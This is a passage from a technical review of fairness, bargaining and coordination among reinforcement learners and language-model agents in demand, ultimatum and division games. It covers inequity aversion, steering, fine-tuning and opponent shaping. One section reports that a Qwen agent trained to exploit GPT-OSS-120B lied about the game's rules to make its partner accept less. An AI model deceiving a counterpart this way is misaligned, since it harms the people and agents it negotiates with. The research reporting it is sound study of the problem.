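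With that advice, one agent bid 0.1 while its partner bid 0.2. The lower bidder wrote that it was still earning more than the 0.50 it had received before, and it kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage its partner to lower its own bid and equalise their profits. Over three successive ten-round runs, the pair approached the best joint outcome. The agents could therefore follow a cooperative plan and tolerate a temporary disadvantage, but because the advice gave them the plan, they had far less opportunity to show that they would have found it themselves.

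From the agents' reasoning and choices, Yao and colleagues reconstruct what each agent seems to maximise:

$$V_i=\pi_i+\theta_i\sum_{j\ne i}\hat\pi_{i,j}-\frac{\gamma_i}{2}\sum_{j\ne i}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second adds its estimate of the other agents' payoffs, weighted by $\theta_i$, and the third, weighted by $\gamma_i$, penalises it for choosing a different action from theirs. In a demand game, the third term would favour equal demands, but it would favour 4–4 and 6–6 as much as 5–5, so fairness in the sense of acting alike would not prevent waste.

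The reconstruction also shows that when the agents didn't know a partner's values, they estimated its payoff by assuming that it valued things as they did. This works for identical players, but not when the units are worth more to one of them.

These results don't carry over easily to the demand game, where joint restraint wastes part of the resource. A model that has learned to treat restraint as cooperative might do well in the allocation and Cournot games but repeatedly demand 4 in the demand game.

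### Do models take turns?

The repeated Battle of the Sexes is a cleaner test of turn-taking. As in the concert game above, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If insisting on one's favourite is like demanding 6 and giving way is like demanding 4, each successful match corresponds to a 6–4 split. No outcome is equivalent to 5–5, so the players can get equal payoffs without waste only by alternating. The game is harsher than the demand game in one respect, because two players who both give way fail to match, while two who both demand 4 in the demand game still earn 4 each.

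People often learn to alternate in this game, but *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 did not. It mostly chose the option it preferred, gave way only occasionally when GPT-3.5 kept choosing the other one, and did poorly with a partner that alternated. Changing the payoffs changed which option GPT-4 preferred, but it still didn't take turns.

A calculation with demands of 4 and 6 shows how much a player can lose this way. Against a partner that alternates between them, a player that always demands 6 averages 3 units, because both players demand 6 every second round and get nothing. A player that always demands 4 averages 4, and one that demands 6 when its partner demands 4, and 4 when its partner demands 6, averages 5. A player that can't follow the alternation would therefore do better always demanding 4 than always demanding 6.

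Results varied widely between models in *FAIRGAME* (2025), which used the same game. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose conflicting options in the first round. By the end, GPT-4o had reached moderate coordination, Mistral Large was still moderately misaligned, and Llama remained largely uncoordinated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better aligned from the start and finished close to perfect coordination. The score measures only whether choices matched, so we can't tell from it whether the Claude players took turns or one always got its preferred option.

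Together with the price-haggling results, this suggests that language models start with much of a convention already in place and learn only part of it during play. Pairs whose first choices are compatible can have a stable pattern from the first round, while other pairs may improve over later rounds or never recover. Current models seem able to reach both equal splits and unequal splits based on roles, but the evidence for spontaneous turn-taking is weak and comes from old models.

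Messages don't reliably help models coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), models played the Battle of the Sexes with and without communication in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. The effect of communication varied considerably between models and languages. Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages in English and Arabic, especially when they played only once. Small differences between conditions could be noise, though, because the researchers ran fewer repetitions of this game to save computing costs. By contrast, chat raised efficiency in Feltovich and Swierzbinski's demand-game experiment with people.

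### Errors that distort repeated runs

Several details of these experiments can change the division or make it look like something else:

- Leaked reasoning. In one of Potter and colleagues' printed games, the open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b passed its raw working to its partner along with its answer. That game was a beauty contest, in which each player tries to name two-thirds of the average of both numbers. The partner, a Llama model, had opened with 50 and switched to 0 after reading an explanation of why 0 was the rational choice. In a demand game, the raw working could reveal the smallest share a model would accept. Experimenters should pass on only the demand, and treat shared reasoning as a separate condition.

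- Fixed role order. In all three of Ríos and colleagues' games, the same role always opens, so the effect of being the seller is mixed up with the effect of naming the first price. Letting the buyer open in half of the games would separate them. Simultaneous games avoid the problem only if the players' labels and the order of information in the prompt also vary.

- A known last round. In Yao and colleagues' reconstruction, the weight that an agent gives to its partner's payoff shrinks in proportion to the rounds remaining. In a ten-round game between agents that can see each other's actions and have kept cooperating, it would be about 0.9 in round 2 and 0.1 in round 10. Averaging over all ten rounds would hide this decline. If the game instead continues after each round with a probability of 90 percent, it lasts ten rounds on average and no player knows when it will end.

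- Uncertainty about whether the game repeats. In a printed public-goods game from the same study as the dollar game, a Gemma model entering its second round still wrote about future rounds as a hypothetical possibility. A player that doesn't expect another round has no reason to invest in a convention. The prompt should state that more rounds will follow, even if it doesn't say how many.

- Arithmetic slips. The Llama model in the beauty contest had named 50 while its partner named 0. It took the average to be 50, although it was 25, and credited itself with a score of 83.3 when the correct score was 66.7. A model that makes this kind of mistake about a collision may raise its demand when it should lower it. A short quiz on the payoffs before the first round would identify such models, and a program should calculate and report every result.

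- Advice in the prompt. Telling agents that mutual restraint pays, as Yao and colleagues did, tests whether they can carry out a strategy. An experimenter who wants to know whether they would discover it needs a second group that receives only the rules.

- Too few samples. Four games of five rounds give 20 rounds per pair. If a pair truly collides in a fifth of rounds, 20 independent rounds will usually contain anywhere from 1 to 7 collisions. Rounds within a game aren't independent either, because one bad opening can affect the next four. Potter and colleagues can still estimate an average trend across 276 pairs, but a claim that one particular model takes more from another needs many separate games between those two.

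## Changing rewards and preferences so that agents value equal shares

A designer can leave the rules of a demand game alone and change what the agents value. The usual way is to subtract a penalty for inequality from each agent's reward. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula in 1999 as a model of human behaviour. If an agent receives $r$ and its partner receives $s$, the agent's utility is

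$$U=r-\alpha\max(s-r,0)-\beta\max(r-s,0)$$

The weight $\alpha$, or envy, sets how much the agent dislikes getting less than its partner, and $\beta$, or guilt, sets how much it dislikes getting more. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a player who gets 4 units while its partner gets 6 has a utility of 2, and the partner has a utility of 5. An independent learner needs its partner's payoff as well as its own to calculate its utility.

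### Which conventions survive the penalty

Take a resource of size 1, and suppose a player's partner leaves it a share $x$ of less than half. If the player takes that share, the gap between them is $1-2x$, so its utility is $x-\alpha(1-2x)$. If it demands more, both get nothing and its utility is zero. It therefore prefers a collision when

$$x<\frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$ the threshold is one third, so every split more unequal than 1/3 to 2/3 stops being an equilibrium, while less unequal splits remain equilibria. The threshold approaches one half as $\alpha$ grows but never reaches it. Ruling out a 6–4 split in the ten-unit game requires an $\alpha$ above 2.

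Guilt has even less effect. If the favoured player lowers its demand by a small amount $\delta$, it loses $\delta$ and the gap shrinks by $\delta$, so its utility changes by $(\beta-1)\delta$. It therefore gains from the concession only if $\beta$ exceeds 1. The threshold is this high because the partner doesn't receive the units the player gives up. In a dictator game the partner does receive them, so the gap shrinks by $2\delta$ and a $\beta$ above 0.5 is enough to produce an equal split.

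The review *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reports that Fehr and Schmidt assumed $\beta$ is below 1 and no larger than $\alpha$. It explains that a player with a $\beta$ above 1 would give away all its money, though in a two-player demand game the player would stop once the payoffs were equal.

Larger weights remove the unequal conventions from the ten-unit game, but they make wasteful ones stable. If both players have the same weights, the equilibria in fixed demands are:

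| Envy ($\alpha$) | Guilt ($\beta$) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5–5, 6–4, 4–6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5–5, 6–4, 4–6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5–5, 6–6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 5–5, 4–4 |

In the third row, two players who both demand 6 get nothing, but neither gains by dropping to 4 because its utility would then be −2. In the last row, two players who both demand 4 leave 2 units unclaimed because neither wants more than the other. When both players have the same weights, 5–5 is never the only equilibrium. The penalty narrows the range of unequal conventions, but something else has to select the equal split.

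Moderate weights could still influence which convention learners reach. Against a partner that demands 4, 5 and 6 equally often, a player without the penalty does best by demanding 4. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, demanding 4 has an average utility of 3, demanding 5 has 3.17 and demanding 6 has 1.67. Early learning would favour 5, even though the equilibria are unchanged.

### Learning automata with a taste for equality

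In an early test of this idea, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, gave the inequity-averse utility to learning automata playing the demand game. Learning automata are very simple reinforcement learners. Each one keeps an average demand and a spread around it. In every round it tests the average and one random demand nearby, then moves the average toward whichever earned more.

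Between 2 and 100 automata divided 100 units, with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.3$. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and most settings had 1,000 runs. The researchers also added a veto to the demand game, which let any agent with negative utility cancel a successful division for everyone. With two agents, either one could therefore reject a share below about 27 units.

The ordinary learning rule failed in every two-player run because payoffs drop to zero when the demands exceed the resource. A small overshoot could cause a large error in an automaton's average demand, and an automaton stopped learning if both of its test demands earned nothing. The researchers therefore capped the size of each step and made automata lower their demands when both tests earned nothing. With these changes, two automata averaged 48.2 units each and kept a valid division in every run. Ten automata averaged 9.8 units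 each. A hundred automata also succeeded in every run once the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth.

These results are weaker evidence for the penalty than they look, because the main runs started from an equal split, the two-player agents never used the veto, and no run used plain payoffs for comparison. De Jong and colleagues report that other valid starting points made no significant difference. But average payoffs across many random starts would be nearly equal even if each pair kept an unequal split, so the individual splits would be more informative.

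The penalty may have helped by leading the poorer player to raise its demand faster than the richer player, an effect the equilibrium analysis doesn't cover. When some of the resource is unclaimed, one more unit adds 1.6 to the poorer player's utility but only 0.7 to the richer player's.

The veto also protects the worst-off agent less in larger groups. With $n$ agents, that agent accepts any share of at least $\alpha/(\alpha n+n-1)$. At $\alpha=0.6$, this minimum is 55 percent of an equal share for two agents and 40 percent for ten.

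The follow-up study, *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008), dropped the penalty and instead had some automata set an example of fair play. Between 10 and 10,000 automata played ultimatum games over 10 units with their neighbours in a network. In the main comparison, a third of them never learned and always offered 4.5 and refused anything less. Each of the rest learned a single number that served as both its offer and the minimum it would accept.

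On a fixed network, neighbours agreed in about 60 percent of games after learning. When agents could drop partners who offered too little and link to someone else, agreement rose above 80 percent and the learners settled on about 4.5. This took roughly 500 games per agent, whatever the size of the population. Without the fixed agents, whose behaviour never changed, offers fell almost to zero, yet agreement was still about 63 percent. The near-equal norm evidently came from the fixed agents.

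### Deep learners with the same utility

Later researchers gave the same utility to deep reinforcement learners, but in other games. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) extended the formula from single decisions to games that unfold over many steps. It tested agents in Cleanup and Harvest, two games in which selfish behaviour damages a shared resource. The paper attributes much of the improvement in cooperation to the penalty, which helps agents connect an action with harm that would otherwise show up much later. Agents in a demand game learn their payoffs immediately, so this benefit may not carry over. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024) used the utility in a simulated economy with trade and voting.

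*Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) studied a game closer to the demand game because the players' interests directly conflict. Two Q-learners competed for the larger of two rewards. They could settle on one player always winning or on taking turns. The paper concludes that an aversion to falling behind, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$, helps learners coordinate.

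A penalty that compares payoffs round by round also lowers the utility of turn-taking. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, players who alternate between 6–4 and 4–6 have an average utility of 3.5, while players who always split 5–5 have 5. If the designer instead applies the penalty to average payoffs over many rounds, both patterns give an average utility of 5. In games without a 5–5 option, this choice could determine whether agents value taking turns.

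### Prompting and steering language models

Researchers can infer these weights from a language model's choices. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fits both weights to a model's behaviour in the ultimatum game. If the smallest share a responder accepts is $x$, the threshold above gives $\alpha=x/(1-2x)$.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated the weights from three games, including the ultimatum game. For GPT-4o, now an old model, they found an $\alpha$ of 0.04 and a $\beta$ of 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the model would share equally in a dictator game, because its $\beta$ is above 0.5. In a demand game it would still demand 6 when its partner demands 4, because its $\beta$ is below 1. Lu and colleagues caution that the estimates summarise the model's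 choices and may not describe how it makes them.

Developers can try to change such preferences with instructions or by steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it produces an answer. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on Llama-3.3-70B. The model played the ultimatum game, accepting or rejecting offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100.

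The researchers tested two kinds of steering. For the first, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. They found a feature for altruism and strengthened it. For the second, they used a linear probe to learn the direction in the activations that separates accepted from rejected offers, then pushed the activations along that direction.

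In the ultimatum game, the model began to accept offers at about 30 tokens without any intervention. An instruction to be altruistic made it accept offers of 10. Worked examples with written reasoning moved the threshold gradually between about 10 and 40, depending on how many of the examples accepted. Steering with the probe shifted the threshold across targets from 30 to 60. Steering was clearly better than prompting at changing how the model gambled, but its advantage was smaller in the ultimatum game.

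In this study, "altruism" means accepting less, the opposite of insisting on an equal share. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 40 tokens correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.13, 0.75 and 2. No $\alpha$ corresponds to 60, because a responder with that threshold also rejects an equal split. A designer who wants equal shares needs a threshold just below 50, so both the direction and the strength of the steering matter.

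Steering toward generosity can also overshoot an equal split. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed the average difference between Qwen 2.5-7B's activations when it gave altruistic answers and when it gave selfish ones. Adding three times this difference to the model's activations raised its average gift in a $100 dictator game from $15 to $55. If two such models each demanded the $45 they would keep, they would leave $10 unclaimed. Steering away from altruism had weak effects, and at high strength it increased offers.

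The study included a game very close to the demand game, in which two players simultaneously choose how many fish to take from a lake, and the stock collapses if the total exceeds 100. But Sun and Zhang report only another language model's ratings of how altruistic the answers sounded in this game. These ratings are a poor substitute for the number of fish taken, because in a game about compensating someone for a loss, steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only half.

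They also found that a model's own altruism and the altruism it expects from others have partly separate representations. In a demand game, a model that expects others to be generous has a reason to ask for more, so a developer who strengthened both representations at once might see little change in the model's demands.

A clear instruction may work better than steering if the goal is simply an equal split. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B choose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, and scored how strongly it avoided unequal divisions. The model scored 0.09 unmodified, 0.57 with the best steering method for this trait, 0.52 with a prompt that only named the intended persona, and 0.80 with a prompt that also explained how the persona decides. Wang and colleagues treat the last prompt as an artificial upper bound because it states the rule, but this is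 not a drawback for a developer who wants the model to follow that rule.

### Fine-tuning on a stated preference

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the preference doesn't depend on an instruction in each prompt. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples from a sequential prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the other learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if its partner acted as it did. Neither learned inequity aversion, and the researchers mostly chose examples in which an inequity-averse player would have acted differently.

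Both versions nevertheless rejected more unequal offers in the ultimatum game than the original model did. On average, the original model accepted 92 percent of unequal offers, the self-interested version 56 percent and the moral version 49 percent. When offered 15 points out of 100, the self-interested version always refused, although refusing left it with only 10. A player that maximises its own payoff should have taken the 15. According to the paper, a player with the moral preference should also accept any offer.

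Training on one game therefore changed behaviour in another, but not in the way the stated preference required. The models also proposed equal splits every time, so someone who looked only at the outcomes might conclude that they had learned to be fair.

No one seems to have published an attempt to fine-tune a language model directly on inequity-averse choices. The same method could produce such a model, using examples that calculate the best demand for given values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The ultimatum results suggest that the examples should include demand games, and that researchers should test whether the model has learned the preference or only the answer "half".

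### What a preference for equality costs

An agent that refuses unequal shares gives up real payoffs. With $\alpha=1$, it turns down 0.3 of the resource if its partner insists on 0.7. It gains from refusing only if the partner then lowers its demand. If the partner is stubborn or its behaviour is fixed, both get nothing for as long as they keep playing. Language models may accept such losses too readily. In *Outraged AI*, a punisher had to give up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points to wipe out an unfair player's earnings, and the study concludes that models gave emotion priority over this loss.

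Against an ordinary payoff-maximising partner, guilt can hurt an agent and envy can help it. In the ten-unit game, if a player has a guilt weight $\beta$ above 1 and no envy, the convention that gives it 6 disappears, leaving it with 5 or 4. If it instead has an envy weight $\alpha$ above 2 and no guilt, the convention that gives it 4 disappears, leaving it with 5 or 6. Developers who care only about their own agent's payoff would therefore give it envy without guilt, but if both players' developers do this, permanent collision becomes an equilibrium.

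The formula also assumes that equal payoffs are fair. If two players produced 7 and 3 of the 10 units and divide them by contribution, the second player would reject its 3 units with $\alpha=1$, because they are less than a third of the total. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck describe experiments in which people gave less to richer partners and accepted less from poorer ones, but the formula does not include what each player had before the game.

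A designer could compare each player's payoff with what that player is entitled to, so that a 7–3 division counts as equal in this example. The agents would then need to agree on who is entitled to what. If they disagree, a stronger aversion to inequality makes both less willing to lower their demands.

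## Training agents to reward fair partners and resist greedy ones

Without changing an agent's preferences, a designer can try to teach it to cooperate with cooperative partners and give little to partners that try to take everything. Independent learners rarely develop this behaviour, because each adjusts to its partner's current behaviour and ignores how its own behaviour will change what the partner learns. Opponent shaping is training that takes this effect into account.

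### How LOLA looks ahead

The best-known early method is LOLA, whose agents failed to coordinate across runs in the concert game. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two agents' parameters, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their average payoffs. An ordinary learner raises $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA agent raises its payoff against the partner as it will be after one more update:

$$V^1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\Delta\theta_2=\alpha\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2$$

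In the game with demands of 4 and 6, this can make an agent more aggressive. Let $p$ and $q$ again be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 demand 6. Player 2's next update changes $q$ by $\alpha(2-6p)$, so player 2 backs off more if player 1 demands 6 more often. Taking this into account, player 1 follows the slope

$$(2-6q)+12\alpha(6p-1)$$

The first part is the ordinary slope, and the second is positive whenever $p$ is above $1/6$. If both players start by demanding 6 half the time and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an ordinary learner has a slope of −1 and demands 6 less often, while a LOLA learner has a slope of 1.4 and demands it more often. Against an ordinary learner, the LOLA learner ends up with 6. Two LOLA learners end up always demanding 6 and earn nothing.

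Looking ahead works better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where LOLA agents with memory learned tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, so a learning partner finds that defecting leads to retaliation.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists three limitations of LOLA: it requires the partner's learning rule, relies on noisy second-order derivatives, and accounts for only the immediate effect on the partner's learning. Its computational requirements also grow with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues point out that this makes it impractical for language models.

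### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque and colleagues designed Advantage Alignment to avoid simulating the partner's updates. It uses each agent's advantage, which is the agent's total present and future reward after a round's choices, minus its average total from the same situation. The term $r-b$ in the earlier policy-gradient rule is a simple version of the advantage.

The method assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and favours choices with higher long-run value. That value depends partly on what the agent does in later rounds. If the partner's earlier choice was good for the agent, the agent can encourage it by treating the partner well afterwards. If the choice was bad, the agent can discourage it by treating the partner badly. The derivation turns this into a modified advantage:

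$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

Here $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the agent's and the partner's advantages in round $t$, $\gamma$ discounts rounds that are further apart, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum summarises how well the agent did in earlier rounds. Training then makes choices with a positive $A^*$ more likely, as usual.

For example, let $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the agent had an advantage of either +1 or −1 in each of the two previous rounds. It can concede, losing 1 while its partner gains 2, or grab, which does the reverse.

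| Earlier rounds | Choice | Agent's own advantage | Partner's advantage | Modified advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Concede | −1 | +2 | 2.08 | Concedes more often |
| Good | Grab | +1 | −2 | −2.08 | Grabs less often |
| Bad | Concede | −1 | +2 | −4.08 | Concedes less often |
| Bad | Grab | +1 | −2 | 4.08 | Grabs more often |

An ordinary learner would use only the agent's own advantage and learn to make greedy demands in every case. The agent needs some memory of past rounds to behave differently after good and bad ones.

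Duque and colleagues prove that, under a restrictive assumption about how the policies are parametrised, LOLA's update also contains products of the two agents' advantages. LOQA, a later method that Advantage Alignment builds on, has almost the same extra term. Advantage Alignment therefore does much the same thing with less computation, and it might have some of the same problems.

### The first bargaining experiment

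In 2024, Duque and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks that divided items under the proportional rule, with public values of 5 and 1. Each agent saw the previous round's proposals, which it needed in order to retaliate. The researchers trained ten runs of each method and paired them for 50 games of 16 rounds.

Agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, learned to ask for as much of everything as possible. A second group, trained with PPO on the sum of both players' rewards, did well together, but the first group exploited them because the second group never learned to retaliate. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted an agent that always asked for everything. In one published example, two Advantage Alignment agents began greedily and gradually became more cooperative.

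An unconditional cooperator averaged 0.25 against the agent that always asked for everything, and a second greedy agent averaged 0.30. These scores match the payoffs of 25 and 30 in the earlier table of restrained and greedy players, divided by 100. Retaliating against a greedy partner therefore raises an agent's own score by only 0.05, but according to that table it lowers the partner's score from 0.55 to 0.30.

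Training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues tested the version of each agent that had earned the most during training, not the final version. The scores therefore reflect the best results the method could reach more than what a developer could expect at the end of a run.

The strength of the extra term, $\beta$, also affected whether agents could resist greedy ones. In a game where seven agents harvested apples that grew back only if other apples remained nearby, a $\beta$ of 0.5 mostly produced greedy agents. With a $\beta$ of 1, agents guarded their own bushes and scored best against outsiders. With a $\beta$ of 2, they shared the bushes and collected the most as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them.

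### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Piche and colleagues asked whether language models keep cooperating when each trains on its own rewards. Their paper first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls in each round. The values are always such that each player values one category ten times as much as its partner does, and both value the third equally. A restrained player asks for all of its favourite, none of its partner's favourite and half of the third. A greedy player asks for everything. The rules give these average payoffs per round:

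| | Player 2 restrained | Player 2 greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 restrained | 127.5, 127.5 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| Player 1 greedy | 141.7, 68.3 | 82.5, 82.5 |

In Trust-and-Split, two players with private rock-paper-scissors hands each send one message and propose how to split 10 coins. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. After the round, each player sees the other's hand and proposal, so it can find out if its partner lied. Two honest players who give every coin to the winning hand average 50 each, while two who always ask for everything average 27.5.

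The ordinary training method was a multi-agent version of GRPO. The researchers ran several games with the same item values or hands, compared each game's return with the average of the others, and made the text from games with higher returns more likely. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, mostly with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models from all three families became greedy in both games and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt called the two moves A and B and didn't name the game.

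The evidence that training destroys cooperation varies by game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the two division games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing. Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greed, so they had little successful cooperation to lose. In Trust-and-Split, trained agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins, so honest communication was not enough to produce restraint.

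Training on the sum of both rewards fixed this when both players had the same training. In Trust-and-Split, such agents averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. But against greedy agents they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents averaged 50.6. They gave up more than the game required, since an agent that asked for every coin whenever it held the winning hand would have averaged at least 25 against any partner.

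Summed rewards can also fail when there are many cooperative agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies and investors deciding how much to spend on reducing climate risk. Agents trained on summed rewards stopped finding the best joint policy once there were more than two companies and two investors. The researchers suspect that each agent's contribution became too hard to separate from the total.

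### What Advantage Alignment changed

Piche and colleagues then trained eight runs of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment. On average, agents played half of their training games against stored earlier versions of themselves. This was meant to stop them from learning to cooperate only with their latest copy. The table shows average payoffs per round, with the first-named agent's payoff first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators follow the fixed restrained rule, and in Trust-and-Split, they are agents trained with summed rewards.

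| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

A greedy partner earned less with the trained agents than they earned with one another, averaging 86.5 compared with 109.8 in Split No-Comm. In a Trust-and-Split game printed in the paper, an agent asked for more after its partner had been greedy, then cooperated again once the partner did.

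But the agents were not consistently fair to generous partners. In Split No-Comm, they scored 134 against an unconditional cooperator, which scored 102.7. Two restrained players would each score 127.5. The update gives an agent a reason to treat a partner well when doing so affects the partner's later choices. An unconditional cooperator stays generous however it is treated, so the agent loses nothing by exploiting it.

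The averages also combine successful and failed runs. Two of the eight runs ended up greedy in each of the two division games, so a developer who trained one agent would have had about a one in four chance of getting a greedy one. If the two greedy runs earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Piche and colleagues attribute the poor runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which eventually made the models drift from the required format.

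Removing parts of the method showed which mattered in each game. These tests used three runs each, and a score of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma means permanent defection:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without grouping games by random seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
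| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The extra term was necessary in every setting. Training against past opponents kept agents from becoming greedy in Split No-Comm but made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. The grouping mattered most in Trust-and-Split, probably because private hands and free conversation make payoffs noisier.

Prompting Qwen models to play tit-for-tat was not a good substitute for the training. The prompted models played tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate robustly in the division games. The training may not transfer easily to other models. All three runs with Olmo3 7B, which used the same settings as for Qwen, broke down in Trust-and-Split after about 400 steps. When $\beta$, which sets the strength of the extra term, was too large, agents could increase that term by making their own advantages negative, so the researchers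 used the smallest value that reliably prevented greed.

### Training an agent to exploit another

An agent can easily prepare for a fixed greedy opponent, so Piche and colleagues ran a harder test. They froze one agent and trained another to earn as much as possible from it in Trust-and-Split.

The researchers first froze GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, and trained the much smaller Qwen model against it. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its partner. It sometimes misstated the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and asked for less, using its reasoning for arithmetic rather than to consider whether its partner was lying. The same approach worked against GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, in a single run.

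New learners trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents ended up cooperating, on average over eight runs. If those agents included the ones from the two greedy runs, cooperation may not have been the best reply to all of them. Still, the result is stronger evidence of robustness than the scores against a fixed greedy agent, because the learner had many chances to find a weakness. It doesn't show that Advantage Alignment makes a model better than GPT-OSS-120B at bargaining in general. The Qwen agents had trained on this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not, and more reasoning might have exposed the false claims.

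### Would this work when greed causes collisions?

These division games use the proportional rule, which makes retaliation and generosity work differently than in the strict demand game.

Under the proportional rule, a player can gain by retaliating against a greedy partner. In Split No-Comm, becoming greedy too raises the player's payoff from 68.3 to 82.5. But in the ten-unit game, retaliating against a partner that always demands 6 earns nothing, so a player trained on ordinary rewards learns to concede and take 4.

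Under the proportional rule, a player that asks for less of something both want also gives its partner more in the same round. But in the ten-unit game, if the demands are 6 and 4 and player 1 drops to 5, player 2 still gets the 4 it asked for. Unless player 2 responds by asking for more in later rounds, its advantage is zero, and so is the extra term meant to reward helping it.

Duque and colleagues also prove that their update leaves Nash equilibria unchanged. At an equilibrium, every action a player still takes has the same expected return, so the player's advantages are zero and the term that the update adds disappears. By this theorem, Advantage Alignment wouldn't move a pair off an established 6–4 convention. Training both agents on the sum of their rewards wouldn't either, since 5–5 and 6–4 have the same total.

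The proof is less convincing for the wasteful convention, where both players randomise between 4 and 6, because it averages a player's advantage over the partner's choices, while the update uses the advantage from the actual round. The two match only when both demands are fixed. A player that has just received 6 did better than its average of 4. If it remembers that round, the extra term pushes it toward demanding 4 next, which could start turn-taking. After a collision, both players did worse than average, and the term pushes both toward demanding 6 again. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

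The theorem also does little to explain which convention a pair reaches. In their climate simulation, Duque and colleagues found a reason for Advantage Alignment to favour cooperation early in training. The agent's reward predictions lag behind its improving behaviour, so its estimated advantages are positive on average. Until the predictions catch up, the extra term partly rewards the agent for its partner's gains, much as summed rewards would. In the ten-unit game, this might reduce collisions, but it wouldn't favour 5–5 over 6–4. The explanation doesn't apply to the language-model results, because Piche and colleagues compared games with one another instead of using a learned predictor.

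No one seems to have published a test of opponent shaping in the strict demand game. The planner in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* predicts how its partner will respond to a demand, but it doesn't try to influence how the partner learns.

The closest evidence comes from Chicken, whose incentives resemble those of the game with demands of 4 and 6. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of two-billion-parameter Gemma models to play it. When both models were ordinary learners, each of ten runs settled on one of the two unequal equilibria. The main experiment paired an ordinary learner, which updated after every 20 rounds, with a shaper, which updated only after 100. The shaper's training reward therefore included the effects of several of its partner's updates. Its prompt also contained a running count of past outcomes.

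The shapers steered their partners toward equilibria that the shapers could exploit. In a demand game, this would mean teaching the partner to accept 4, which fits the LOLA calculation above. The same approach promoted cooperation in games where both players wanted the same outcome. Opponent shaping therefore doesn't favour fairness by itself, and a developer who uses it in a demand game might get an agent better at securing 6.

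### A checklist for judging a trained agent

Testing an agent against only one opponent cannot show whether the agent is both fair and hard to exploit. The table compares four simple rules in a long run of the ten-unit game, with the agent's average payoff listed first. The learner in the last column has found its best reply to each rule.

| Agent's rule | With a copy of itself | With a partner that always demands 6 | With a learner trained against it |
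|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Always demand 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
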